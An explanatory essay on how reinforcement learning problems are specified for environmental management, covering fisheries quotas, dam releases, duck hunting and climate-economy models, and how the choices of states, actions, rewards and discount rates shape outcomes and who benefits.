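# Who defines the problem when reinforcement learning is applied to environmental management

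## How a management question becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its best-known successes are in games such as chess and Go. Ecologists and computer scientists have also proposed using it for environmental management tasks such as setting catch limits for fisheries, timing the release of water from dams, and choosing which stretches of sea to protect. Before a program can work on questions like these, somebody has to translate them into a form it can use.

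Before an algorithm can help a manager set a yearly quota for one fish stock, she or someone she hires must write down what she will know about the fishery when she decides, what she may decide, how the fish respond, what makes one year better than another, and how much a good year in 2050 counts compared with a good year now. These answers are the *specification* of the problem. In RL, the answer about how the fish respond is usually a *simulator*, a computer model of the fishery in which the program is trained.

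### The five parts of a Markov decision process

RL researchers usually write such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. The *states* are the possible descriptions of the environment that a decision can depend on. In the simplest fishery, a state is a single number, the total weight (biomass) of the stock. The *actions* are the choices available to the program, such as how much fish to harvest. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the stock's earlier history. The *reward* is the number the program receives after each step, for instance the tonnes of fish landed. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future.

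*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contains a fishery small enough to follow by hand. Its stock changes from one year to the next like this:

$$s_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; s_t + g\,s_t(1 - s_t/K) - h_t + \varepsilon_t\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the biomass in year $t$, $h_t$ the harvest, $K$ the stock the habitat can support, $g$ the growth rate when fish are few, and $\varepsilon_t$ a random shock. The survey's numbers imply $K = 10$ and $g = 0.4$, so growth peaks at 1 unit a year when the stock is 5. Without shocks, harvesting 1 unit a year from that level keeps the stock at 5 indefinitely, while harvesting 1.5 units a year reduces it to less than one year's harvest by the seventh year.

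A *policy*, in RL, is a rule that gives an action for each state. (It has nothing to do with public policy, at least not yet.) "Harvest nothing below 5 units, and everything above" is a policy. To compare two of them the program needs a single score, and Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, give the usual one, the expected discounted reward:

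$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything random. If the reward is the catch, γ is 0.95 and the years run on without limit, the steady harvest of 1 unit in the fishery above scores 20, and the harvest of 1.5 scores about 9.5. An RL algorithm searches for the policy with the highest score after people have fixed the states, the actions, the reward and the discount factor.

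### Adaptive management

Wildlife agencies already work much like this. *Adaptive management*, a term from the 1970s, means managing a natural resource in repeated rounds of acting, monitoring and revising. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting this way since 1995. Managers monitor the ducks, compare the results with their population models' predictions, give more weight to the models that did well, and set the next season's limits. They calculate the new weights with Bayes' rule. If two models start with equal weight and this year's count was twice as probable under one of them, that model gets a weight of two thirds.

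*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares the two practices. Both use states, actions and rewards, and both look for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Formal adaptive management treats the transition probabilities as the unknown, so learning means narrowing down a list of candidate models. The kind of RL that interests Chapman, Xu and colleagues adjusts the policy directly, without such a list. They think this is closer to how an experienced manager behaves, since she doesn't need an equation to cut the quota after a year in which duck numbers fell sharply.

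Adaptive management, like RL, can include deliberate exploration. In its *active* form, a manager picks some actions partly for what they will reveal, while in its *passive* form she learns only from what monitoring happens to show. *Adaptive management for recreational fisheries* (2026) compares the benefits and drawbacks of each, using cases that range from zoning on the Great Barrier Reef to fish stocking in Germany. An RL program explores freely while it trains, but in high-stakes settings its operators usually let it apply only what it has already learned.

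### Three ways to find a policy

When somebody knows the transition probabilities and the states are few, nobody needs RL. *Exact dynamic programming* finds the best policy outright. It rests on an equation for the value of a state, $V(s)$, meaning the largest expected discounted reward obtainable from that state onwards:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

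$T$ holds the transition probabilities and $s'$ is the next state. The computer keeps a table with one row per state and updates every row repeatedly until the numbers settle.

Exact methods need a table with a row for every possible state of the system, and that table can be far too large. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) model walleye, a freshwater fish popular with anglers, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. Their model tracks twenty age classes, so even with only ten levels of abundance per class, the table needs $10^{20}$ rows. Managers also see only one or two survey measurements, with errors, instead of the abundance of each class, which makes an exact solution harder still. People who use exact methods therefore simplify the problem. On the Tallapoosa River in the United States, where a hydropower dam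 affects a species-rich stretch of water, the formal adaptive management model had only three states and four flow regimes, as Chapman and colleagues recount.

*Approximate dynamic programming* keeps the logic of the equation and gives up the full table. It looks for a good policy by repeated simulation, and it accepts that the result may fall short of the best. *Model-free* RL, a close relative, drops $T$ from the calculation as well. In Q-learning, a standard method of this type, the program holds an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

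$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The number α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The update uses only states, actions and rewards that the program has encountered. *Deep* RL replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, so it can handle far larger problems.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested a model-free program, which had no access to the growth equation, on a simple fishery where the best policy is known: catch nothing when the stock is below a threshold and only the excess when it is above. Over 100 simulated runs, the program's total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum, although it set quotas slightly too low, mostly at large stock sizes that were rare in its training. Because the exact answer was already available, this result is a sanity check more than a reason to use RL. A fishery like Alberta's would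 be a reason to use it. In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) ask when the best solution to a simplified model is better than a rough solution to a more accurate one.

### Why "model-free" systems need a model

The name "model-free" is partly misleading, because an algorithm that uses no model still has to get its experience from somewhere, potentially millions of time steps of it. A fishery with a yearly quota supplies one step a year. A program in early training also tries many bad actions, including ones that would wipe out the fish. Past records help a little, but they show only the results of quotas that managers actually set. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the statistical difficulties, also identifies missing exploration data as a central obstacle wherever data are sparse.

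So researchers build a simulator, and somebody still has to choose its transition probabilities, even though the learning algorithm doesn't need to be given them. Each run in the Alberta study lasts a thousand simulated years. The modellers based the growth curves, the death rates and the 2.5 per cent yearly chance of an exceptionally large crop of young fish on earlier research on the lakes. The program learns a policy that works in the simulated lake, but the policy may fail in the real one if the two differ, a problem that engineers call the *reality gap*.

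### Chess and fisheries

RL was developed on problems where most of this work is already done. The rules of chess define the positions, the legal moves, the effect of each move on the board, and what counts as winning, so two teams working independently would write nearly the same specification. A developer may add small rewards for captured pieces to speed up training, but she can always check the result by counting wins.

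A fishery, unlike a game, has no rulebook that defines the state and the actions, so people have to choose them. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) works through the alternatives. The state could be the size of one stock, or it could describe that stock as part of a wider ecosystem, including the people who live from it. The action could be an annual quota, or the closure of particular waters at particular times. Each version has its own best policy, with different effects on which fish are left in the sea and which boats stay in harbour. There is also no equivalent of a count of wins for judging afterwards which version was right, because the reward function itself defined success.

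Chapman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that specifying states, actions and rewards "will necessarily reflect both epistemic values and contextual values of the developer". Epistemic values are standards for good knowledge, such as accuracy and simplicity, while contextual values are the moral, political, economic and personal values that come from the research setting. They then ask "who has the power and capacity to define problems and develop RL algorithms?"

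The quoted sentence and the question after it need different kinds of support. Whether values necessarily enter a specification depends on how modelling works, and if they do, that is as true of a spreadsheet as of a neural network. Whether the developer gains power as a result depends on somebody acting on the output. The 2022 paper concedes much of the first point, acknowledging that people with power over environmental decisions already determine whose picture of the environment counts and that RL passes the issue on to a new group. According to the paper, RL also puts the decision itself into the model. A climate projection can leave open what governments might do, whereas an RL version has to list their options. The finished policy is also harder to question than an ordinary equation. One could add that computing limits used to dictate part of the specification. Once a program can handle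 more than three states and four actions, somebody has to decide how many more to include and which ones.

### How far RL is in use

In 2022 the same authors called RL-driven environmental decision-making "still primarily a proposed, rather than implemented, idea". That description still mostly fits the 2025 and 2026 research on public decisions about fish, rivers and protected areas.

RL has come closest to real use in wastewater treatment. *Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control* describes a controller operating in a full-scale plant and trained with the help of a mathematical model of the process. It uses a form of dynamic programming that its developers based on ideas from RL. They also remark that few AI systems have reached full-scale plants. A doctoral thesis from Delft, *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*,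 develops and evaluates deep RL controllers for aeration, mainly for plants in Italy, France and the Netherlands. In 2026 the company RLCore launched a continually learning system designed to work alongside a plant's existing controls. The announcement, Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, shows that the product is on offer but not that any plant uses it. Treatment plants probably come first because their sensors provide data quickly and the simulator has to cover only one set of tanks.

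Deployment is further behind for rivers and dams. *Reinforcement learning applications in water resource management* (2025), a systematic review of forty articles, found that researchers train their programs mainly in simulators, and *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) lists river flow regulation among the fields where most studies have not moved on to physical deployment. The Chinese city of Ningbo has a system that recommends water releases and updates them every five minutes, but Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) describes the system's core as an AI forecasting model and does not mention RL. News of "AI" running a reservoir is therefore weak evidence that anyone has written a reward function for it.

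The work on the Alberta fishery has also been done only in simulation so far. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues report that managers of the roughly thirty lakes set catches using an indicator-based method that relies on autumn net surveys. The learned rules are a proposal for improving on that method.

Any influence that RL developers have over public decisions of this sort today probably comes through research and advice. One example is CAPTAIN, a program that uses RL to choose areas for protection. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) tested new versions of it on marine data from New Zealand, with 583 species and a budget of 17,000 grid cells to protect. The model projected that 60 species would end up critically endangered without protection, compared with five or six under the trained policies. Its 340 decision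 steps do not correspond to any particular number of years. The researchers intend such tools to inform human decision-makers, and they note that turning a recommended map into protected waters involves legal, political and stakeholder processes that the model leaves out.

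## Choosing the states and the actions

A policy gives one action for each state, so it has to treat alike any two situations that the state description does not distinguish. If $\phi(x)$ is the description that a specification assigns to a real situation $x$, then

$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\phi(x_1)) = \pi(\phi(x_2))$$

and no amount of training gets round this. Training can only find the action that works best on average over all the situations that share a description.

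Suppose two fish stocks each weigh 100 tonnes. One consists of 50,000 adults of 2 kilograms, the other of 400,000 juveniles of 250 grams. A rule that sets the quota at 13 per cent of total weight allows 13 tonnes from either, which is 6,500 adults or 52,000 juveniles, most of which have never spawned. A manager who knew the ages might allow 20 tonnes of adults and no juveniles, since the young fish will weigh several times as much in a few years. If she knows only the total weight, she has to pick one quota for both cases, and the best choice depends on how often she faces each.

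A fish stock that has grown from 30 tonnes to 100 in a year is probably full of young fish. A state that includes only the stock's current total weight therefore violates the Markov assumption, because earlier weights also help predict its future. RL researchers call such a problem *partially observed* and often address it by adding earlier measurements to the state.

### What mean weight is worth

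Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested how much a better description of the fish population helps, using their simulated Alberta walleye population with twenty age classes. They trained two neural networks to choose the fraction of catchable fish to harvest each year. One network received a single number from a simulated net survey, the total weight of fish that the nets can catch. The other also received the mean weight per fish. Both numbers had random errors of about 10 per cent.

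For comparison, the researchers used three simpler rules, none of which needs mean weight. The first harvests the same fraction of the stock every year. The second is the precautionary rule that Canada's government recommends, which stops fishing when the stock is low and raises the harvested fraction linearly as the stock recovers. The third has the same shape, but a computer search picks its three parameters.

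They repeated everything for three rewards. The simplest was the total weight of the catch. A "risk-averse" reward raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, so that doubling one year's catch multiplies the reward by only about 1.5 and steady catches do relatively well. A "trophy" reward counted only fish older than ten. These are the average scores over 500 simulated runs (only scores in the same column are comparable):

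| Rule | Total catch | Risk-averse | Trophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fraction | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, total and mean weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Mean weight helped only with the trophy reward, although the researchers had expected it to help with every reward. Under the trophy reward, the network that used mean weight scored about 30 per cent more than any other rule. After one of the rare years when the lake produced unusually large numbers of young fish, this network waited until those fish were roughly eight to fifteen years old and then took a large share of them in a short period. The other rules fished more or less steadily.

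With the risk-averse reward, the network given more information did slightly worse. Extra information can't make the best possible rule worse, since a rule doesn't have to use it, so this must be a failure of training. The researchers suspect that the network reacted too strongly to errors in the weight measurement.

Whether mean weight belongs in the state therefore depends on the reward as well as on the biology of walleye. A developer who tested it with total catch as the reward would drop it, with good evidence. Anglers who want large fish would then lose out, although nobody had decided against them. The result comes from one simulated species and a reward with a very sharp cut-off at age ten, though the researchers think something similar may hold for other rewards that depend on age.

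### Climate and the duck models

The network that received only total weight as input did well partly because it was trained in a simulator that still included all twenty age classes. It couldn't respond to a bumper crop specifically, but bumper crops occurred during training, so the rule it learned accounted for them on average. If a factor is missing from the simulator too, the learned rule won't account for it even on average.

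The population models used to manage duck hunting in the United States do not include climate change, and Chapman and colleagues report that this omission has begun to limit how useful the method is. The updating described earlier can't fix the problem. Suppose there are two candidate models, one optimistic about how fast ducks reproduce and one pessimistic, and the prairies where the ducks nest are slowly drying out. Each year there are fewer ducks than either model predicted. Bayes' rule shifts weight to the pessimistic model because its predictions are closer, although they are lower for a reason unrelated to drought. If the drying continues, even that model will predict too many ducks. Managers could add climate to the models, but this would add uncertainty and make the calculation harder.

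The method is still in use, as the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* shows. The agency's 2026 survey put total breeding ducks at 33.4 million, close to the year before, but the mallard estimate fell to its lowest in 33 years, according to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026). The models still support generous hunting seasons. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* reports that scientists and biologists think water on the prairies currently affects duck numbers far more than hunting does. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with close ties to hunters, has an interest in that conclusion. But if the scientists are right, a generous season may be the correct answer to the question the models are used to answer, which is how many ducks hunters can take.

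The model determines only part of the decision. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service says the factors it considers when setting the rules include the condition of breeding and wintering habitat, the number of hunters and the expected harvest. Officials can consider what the modellers left out. They could do the same with the output of an RL system, provided somebody tells them what is missing.

### Three states on the Tallapoosa

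The model of the flow problem on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama drastically simplified both the states and the actions. R.L. Harris Dam releases water in pulses to generate electricity, but people downstream also cared about fish and boating. Chapman and colleagues point out that the model's three states had to cover many species, recreation, dam revenue and seasonal temperature, and that its four flow regimes had to cover a nearly unlimited range of release schedules. They ask whether a fuller model could have captured the trade-offs between people's demands and the river's ecology.

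The decision network, shown in slides by Elise Irwin of the US Geological Survey (Irwin (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Management*), looks richer than that. It covers six fish species, boatable days, erosion, lake levels and power generation. It combines the four flow regimes with two other choices, whether to provide October flows and which of four seasonal "windows of opportunity" to use, which makes 32 combinations. The figure of three probably comes from the ratings, because most of the fish and habitat variables can only be rated high, moderate or low.

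Ratings like these group many different conditions together, so "moderate" covers everything from nearly healthy to nearly in trouble. The network then combines the six fish ratings into a single "fish population value". In the network as shown, the stippled studfish had an 80 per cent chance of a low rating, while the spotted bass, a sport fish, had a 51 per cent chance of a high one. A river that is good for bass and bad for studfish can easily get the same combined value as a river that is bad for bass and good for studfish.

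The overall scores of the four flow regimes were also close, ranging from 249.8 to 260.1, with the existing operation at 256.6, so a different boundary between "moderate" and "low" might have changed the ranking. The top-scoring regime is labeled "APC", apparently for the Alabama Power Company, which owns the dam.

All these options concern how much water to release and when. But Irwin and Nichols (2014) explain that the dam's turbines draw water from deep in the reservoir, which makes the river colder while they run. An intake nearer the surface would be an obvious remedy to consider, but the network doesn't include that option, so no result could have favoured it. The slides do mention removing the dam, under the heading of trade-offs: "We can't remove large dams", followed by question marks and a row of dollar signs.

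Monitoring ran from 2005 to 2016. *Adaptive Management of Flows from R.L. Harris Dam (Tallapoosa River, Alabama)* (Irwin, 2019) reports that some stakeholders found the response of fish and invertebrates less than satisfactory, and that it was still uncertain how to provide suitable temperatures for wildlife and boatable days for visitors. A higher intake might not have helped either, but comparing release schedules could not show whether it would.

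### What is on the list of actions

In fisheries the usual action is a yearly quota, which limits the total catch but not where boats fish. If juveniles gather in one bay every spring, a closure that moves with the fish can keep boats away from them while letting fishing continue elsewhere. The choice of action also changes who loses out. A quota cut reduces what every quota holder may catch, usually in proportion to their share. Closing the bay mainly affects the boats that work there, especially small ones that can't safely go further out, and has little effect on trawlers that never fished there.

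Choosing which zones to close is a much larger problem than setting a quota. A quota between 0 and 100 tonnes, in steps of one tonne, gives 101 actions. If the fishery has twenty zones and each can be open or closed, there are $2^{20}$ possible maps, over a million, and the manager must choose among them every month. RL software still places few restrictions on what counts as an action, as Lapeyrolerie and colleagues point out, so the designer largely decides which actions to include.

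Fisheries scientists often use simulations to compare harvest rules chosen in advance, a procedure called *management strategy evaluation*. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues object that this cannot show whether a rule outside the chosen set would have done better. Their networks avoid this limit because they can represent almost any relation between the survey numbers and the harvest fraction. But the networks can output only a harvest fraction, so they cannot produce a map of closures, even after six million steps of training.

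The same limits apply at planetary scale. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained a program on two "World-Earth" models, each coupling a simplified climate to a simplified world economy. The program represents a single global decision-maker trying to keep atmospheric carbon below a limit and human welfare above a floor. The work is a proof of concept, and the researchers wanted to study the program's strategies, not to have it make decisions.

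In the larger model, the options are a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and nature protection, each either on or off, which makes eight combinations. The program learned to keep nature protection on throughout and to subsidise renewables most of the time. It had to delay the carbon tax because an immediate tax pushed average consumption below the floor of $7,850 per person per year.

A government might respond to that problem by returning the tax revenue to poor households. The model's list of actions doesn't include this option, and its state couldn't show the effect because it includes consumption only as a world average. If half the world's people consume $15,300 worth of goods a year and the other half $700, the average is $8,000, which meets the model's minimum.

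The smaller model has a different list of options. One, "energy transformation", combines carbon taxes and renewable subsidies. The other, "degrowth", halves the economy's basic growth rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent a year. Starting from the present state of the world, neither was enough on its own at first, and the program stayed within the boundaries only by combining them for a time. If the researchers had left degrowth off the list, the program would presumably have found no lasting way to stay within the boundaries. Readers could then have concluded that the situation was hopeless, even though the program failed only because an option was missing.

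The larger model, however, has no degrowth option, and the program found a sustainable path there without it. The need for degrowth is therefore specific to one simulator with one list of actions and shouldn't be read as a finding about climate policy. The choice of simulator also partly determines the advice on timing. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) returned to the smaller model and found that programs succeeded more consistently when they acted aggressively early on. In the larger model, an early carbon tax breaks the rules.

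Because the program could only turn energy transformation on or off, it switched between the two in quick succession near the boundaries, which amounts to a smaller tax applied continuously. No government could switch a tax on and off that quickly, and Strnad and colleagues suggest offering several tax levels instead.

All these options have losers. A carbon tax hurts people who heat with coal or drive long distances, and subsidies burden whoever funds them. Protecting nature hurts those who would have farmed or logged the land. Slower growth is hardest on countries that are still poor. The models treat humanity as one population, so none of these differences appears in the results. They also assume that somebody can choose these actions for the whole world. When Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*,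 introduced competition, for instance by giving several decision-makers opposing rewards, the simulations rarely reached a desirable climate future.

### Four reasons for leaving something out

Every specification leaves out nearly everything, and usually should. When someone objects to an omission, it helps to know whether the modellers left the item out because it was irrelevant, they had no data on it, including it took too much computation, or the law didn't allow it, since different people can assess each of these reasons.

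A modeller can test whether a variable is irrelevant by training the program with and without it and comparing the scores. When Strnad and colleagues did this in their larger model, hiding the carbon on land and in the air made very little difference, as long as the program still observed how much fossil carbon was left in the ground. As with the walleye, such a result holds only for the reward used in the test.

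A variable can be important even when data on it are missing. In that same model, the amount of carbon left in the ground was essential for timing the carbon tax, but it is also the hardest of the carbon stocks to observe in reality. In *Adaptive Management*, a guide for the US Department of the Interior, Williams and Brown (2012) call incomplete observation a nearly universal condition of managing renewable resources, and they note that staff and funding limit what an agency can monitor. Omitting a variable for lack of data is therefore partly a budget decision that more funding could reverse.

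A simplification that computing limits once required can become unnecessary. An earlier analysis of the smaller World-Earth model divided its states into a grid to make the calculation manageable, and certain safe paths appeared impossible. The RL program, which needed no grid, found those paths. People may keep such a simplification after it is no longer needed because they are used to the old list of states.

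Legal remit is the hardest of the four to judge. Federal hunting regulations exist to provide recreation and sustenance, to help governments manage the birds, and to keep the harvest compatible with bird numbers and habitat, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026). A hunting season can't refill a dried-out wetland, so a model of hunting seasons can reasonably leave wetland restoration off its list of actions. But if water affects the birds far more than hunting does, the most careful part of the analysis covers the action with less effect. Law can also narrow the state. Fisheries analysts often limit themselves to rules based on total stock weight because legislation calls for them. If the list contains only lawful actions, the analysis also can't show how much better the results might be without the legal limits.

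Ziaja argues in *Rules and Values in Virtual Optimization of California Hydropower* that optimisation models of California's dams fall short as decision aids, perhaps because they misrepresent law and politics. Several federal and state agencies share control of the system, and they must follow rigid rules that stay in force for long periods. A model that assumes a single, unconstrained operator will recommend releases that nobody has the authority to order.

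In practice the reasons overlap, and modellers may give the most comfortable one. "We had no data on farm runoff" is easier to say than "our agency doesn't regulate farms". It is worth pressing modellers on why a model omits something people care about, such as habitat in the horseshoe crab model discussed later.

### Knowledge that nobody has measured

Knowledge can be part of the state only if it has a value at every time step and is represented in the simulator where the program trains. A fisherman may know that young fish gather off the river mouth after a wet spring, but this has no effect on the policy until somebody finds a way to record it every year and writes an equation for it.

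Choosing variables this way is most likely to leave out what people who work on the water know, but it also leaves out some of what managers know. Chapman and colleagues give the example of a manager who knows that a quota of zero would be socially or politically unacceptable, which no fish survey would reveal. Because monitoring costs money, the variables that do qualify are mostly ones that some agency or industry once thought worth paying to count.

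The choice of states and actions can exclude a whole way of managing. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues acknowledge that the usual simulation comparisons do not accommodate some Indigenous practices, such as rotating the harvest, and they leave open whether RL could help. Their own simulator has a single lake and one harvest fraction a year, so it could not produce a rule for fishing several lakes in turn, however well such a rule might work. Yet the trophy policy, with its long rests and short bursts of harvesting, looks rather like a rotation in time. The program found this policy without any prior example of rotation, once the reward favoured such a pattern.

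Unmeasured knowledge can also be wrong. The walleye researchers know fisheries well, but their hunch about mean weight failed for two of the three rewards. They found this out only because they had quantified it and tested it. As a compromise, Irwin advises using expert opinion where data run short.

### The case for small specifications

There is a serious case against adding detail to the states and actions, starting with the lack of data. Six fish species with three possible ratings each make $3^6 = 729$ combinations. With 32 possible decisions, that gives 23,328 pairs of situation and action, but the Tallapoosa project had only twelve years of annual monitoring. A model can fill the gaps by assuming that similar situations behave alike, but then most of the answer comes from that assumption. A three-level rating may be better than a state with details nobody has observed.

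More detail also creates more opportunities for error. Programs trained in a single simulator often *overfit*, adapting to quirks that will not carry over to the real world. According to Chapman and colleagues, these quirks can be as trivial as the units of measurement or the length of a training run. Every added variable brings more quirks and more measurement error. Strnad and colleagues found that noisy observations could greatly reduce performance in their more complex model. Training on many varied simulators helps, but someone has to choose the simulators.

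Transparency also matters. *Engaging stakeholders for adaptive management using structured decision analysis* (Irwin, Kathryn and Kennedy, 2009) reports that stakeholders at the start of the Tallapoosa project could look at a diagram and see how it represented their interests. They could do this because the network fitted on one page. A boat owner can check a rule such as "no fishing below this stock size" and plan next year around it, but she can't do that with a neural network that uses forty variables. If public consent matters, a rule that people can understand may well be a better choice than one that performs slightly better.

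A simple rule may perform no worse than a complex one. When the goal was total catch, the precautionary rule with three tuned numbers did as well as either network. With the risk-averse reward, harvesting the same fraction every year did practically as well as anything else. Rules of very different shapes gave almost the same total catch, so managers could choose a simple one or pursue other goals with little loss of yield.

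This seems right as a default for states but less convincing for actions, at least when people first draw up the list. Irwin's slides include a separate exercise on Gulf striped bass that scores 26 options, from a fishing moratorium to educational kiosks, against seven measures in a single table. A rough comparison like that takes little effort and can show which options belong in the formal model.

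A preference for small specifications also doesn't determine which one to use, and a simple state can leave one group worse off. In the walleye scores, a manager who leaves mean weight out of the state loses nothing in total catch, but anglers who want trophy fish lose about a quarter of what they could have had.

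## Choosing the reward and the discount factor

When Montealegre-Mora and colleagues changed the reward in their walleye simulations, they had to retrain the networks, so chance differences in training also affected the scores. A simpler fishery model needs no training because the best stock can be calculated by hand. A researcher can then change only the reward or the discount factor and see the effect.

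### One fishery, four recommendations

Suppose the yearly growth of a stock of $N$ units follows the same curve as in the small fishery described earlier, but in a larger habitat:

$$G(N) = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

with $r = 0.4$ and $K = 100$. The reward for a year is the harvest plus $w$ for each unit of fish in the sea. The manager discounts the future at a rate $d$ per year, which means a discount factor of $1/(1+d)$.

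She is holding the stock steady and considers catching one unit less this year. That costs her 1. Next year she can catch the unit she spared, along with the extra growth it produced, $G'(N)$, and she also gets $w$ because it was there. At the best steady stock, the cost now equals the discounted gain next year:

$$1 = \frac{1 + G'(N) + w}{1 + d}, \quad \text{so} \quad G'(N) + w = d$$

The slope of the growth curve is $G'(N) = r(1 - 2N/K)$. Substituting this and solving for $N$ gives

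$$N = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 + \frac{w - d}{r}\right)$$

The yearly harvest is whatever a stock of that size grows by. (With $d = 0$ the endless sum of rewards is infinite, so the manager compares yearly averages instead, which leads to the same formula.)

| Value of a fish in the sea, $w$ | Discount rate, $d$ | Best stock | Yearly harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 25 | 7.5 |
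| 0.1 | 0 | 62.5 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Fisheries scientists call the harvest of 10 the *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest catch the stock can replace every year. It equals $rK/4$ and comes from a stock half the size the habitat can support. This target also has a political history. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues explain that when growth varies at random, the best strategy is still to aim for this stock size, adjusted for any discounting.

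A manager who discounts the future at 20 per cent a year would fish the stock down from 50 units to 25. Doing so adds 25 units to the catch at once but reduces the catch by 2.5 units every year afterwards. At 20 per cent, that permanent loss has a present value of only $2.5/0.2 = 12.5$ units, which is less than the 25 gained. At 5 per cent, its present value would be 50 units, so she would not fish the stock down to 25.

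When $d$ reaches $r$, it is optimal to fish the stock down to nothing, because even the last few fish multiply no faster than the manager discounts. A discount rate of 40 per cent is unrealistic, and in a real fishery the last fish usually cost more to catch than they sell for. But for a slow-growing species with $r = 0.04$, a rate of only 4 per cent makes depletion optimal.

Choosing each of these numbers is also an ethical decision. A developer who sets $w$ to zero values a fish only if somebody eventually lands it, and gives no weight to a diver's enjoyment of a full sea. Setting $w$ to 0.1 makes a unit of fish that stays in the sea for a year worth a tenth of a unit landed. With $d$ at zero, a catch landed generations from now counts as much as one landed today, while at 20 per cent a catch ten years away counts about a sixth as much. In all four rows, a unit of harvest counts the same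 whether a trawler company or a village lands it.

A reward based only on catch does not necessarily harm the fish. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the quotas their trained program would have set with the actual harvests of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell steeply. Although the program had learned only to maximise catch, its quotas were considerably lower than the real harvests in every year, and it would eventually have closed the fishery. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues can't know whether the stock would have recovered under those quotas.

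The formula depends only on the difference between $w$ and $d$. A manager who cares only about catch and never discounts gets a stock of 50, and so does one who sets both numbers at 0.2, so nobody can work out $w$ or $d$ from the recommended stock alone.

The discount factor may not reflect anyone's values. RL programmers often set it just below 1 because this keeps the sum of future rewards finite and makes learning more stable, and 0.99 is a common default. When decisions are yearly, 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1 per cent a year. In a program that sets a dam's water releases once a day, the same default makes a reward one year away count for less than 3 per cent of one today.

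### The Stern and Nordhaus dispute

Economists have argued about the right discount rate for decades, most publicly over climate change. In 2006 a British government review of climate economics, led by Nicholas Stern, called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus replied within weeks in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), where he traced the difference between Stern's conclusions and those of most earlier models to the discounting.

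Both sides used a formula that splits the discount rate into parts:

$$d = \delta + \eta g$$

The first part, δ, is *pure time preference*, the rate at which people's well-being counts for less only because they live later. The second part, $\eta g$, reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer. Consumption per person grows at rate $g$, and η sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. Stern's figures were $\delta = 0.1$ per cent, $\eta = 1$ and $g = 1.3$ per cent, for a total of 1.4 per cent.

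Nordhaus ran his own climate model, DICE, three times to see which assumption mattered:

| Assumptions | δ | η | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's usual ones | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $17 |
| Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's δ, with η refitted to market data | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |

Changing δ alone raised the price ninefold. Nordhaus objected on economic grounds that Stern's two parameters together imply far more saving, and a lower return on capital, than we observe. Refitting η to match the observed figures returned the price almost to its original level, even though future people still counted nearly as much as present ones.

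Nordhaus also objected to Stern's discounting on moral grounds. Under Stern's growth assumptions, average consumption rises from $7,600 per person in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, or to about $81,000 if climate damage is severe. Nordhaus doubted that the poorer generation ought to make large sacrifices for the richer one. He also calculated that under Stern's discounting, it would be worth paying 15 per cent of a year's world consumption now to prevent damage of 0.01 per cent of output that begins in 2200. He pointed to other defensible ethical rules, such as leaving each generation at least as much total capital as the last one inherited.

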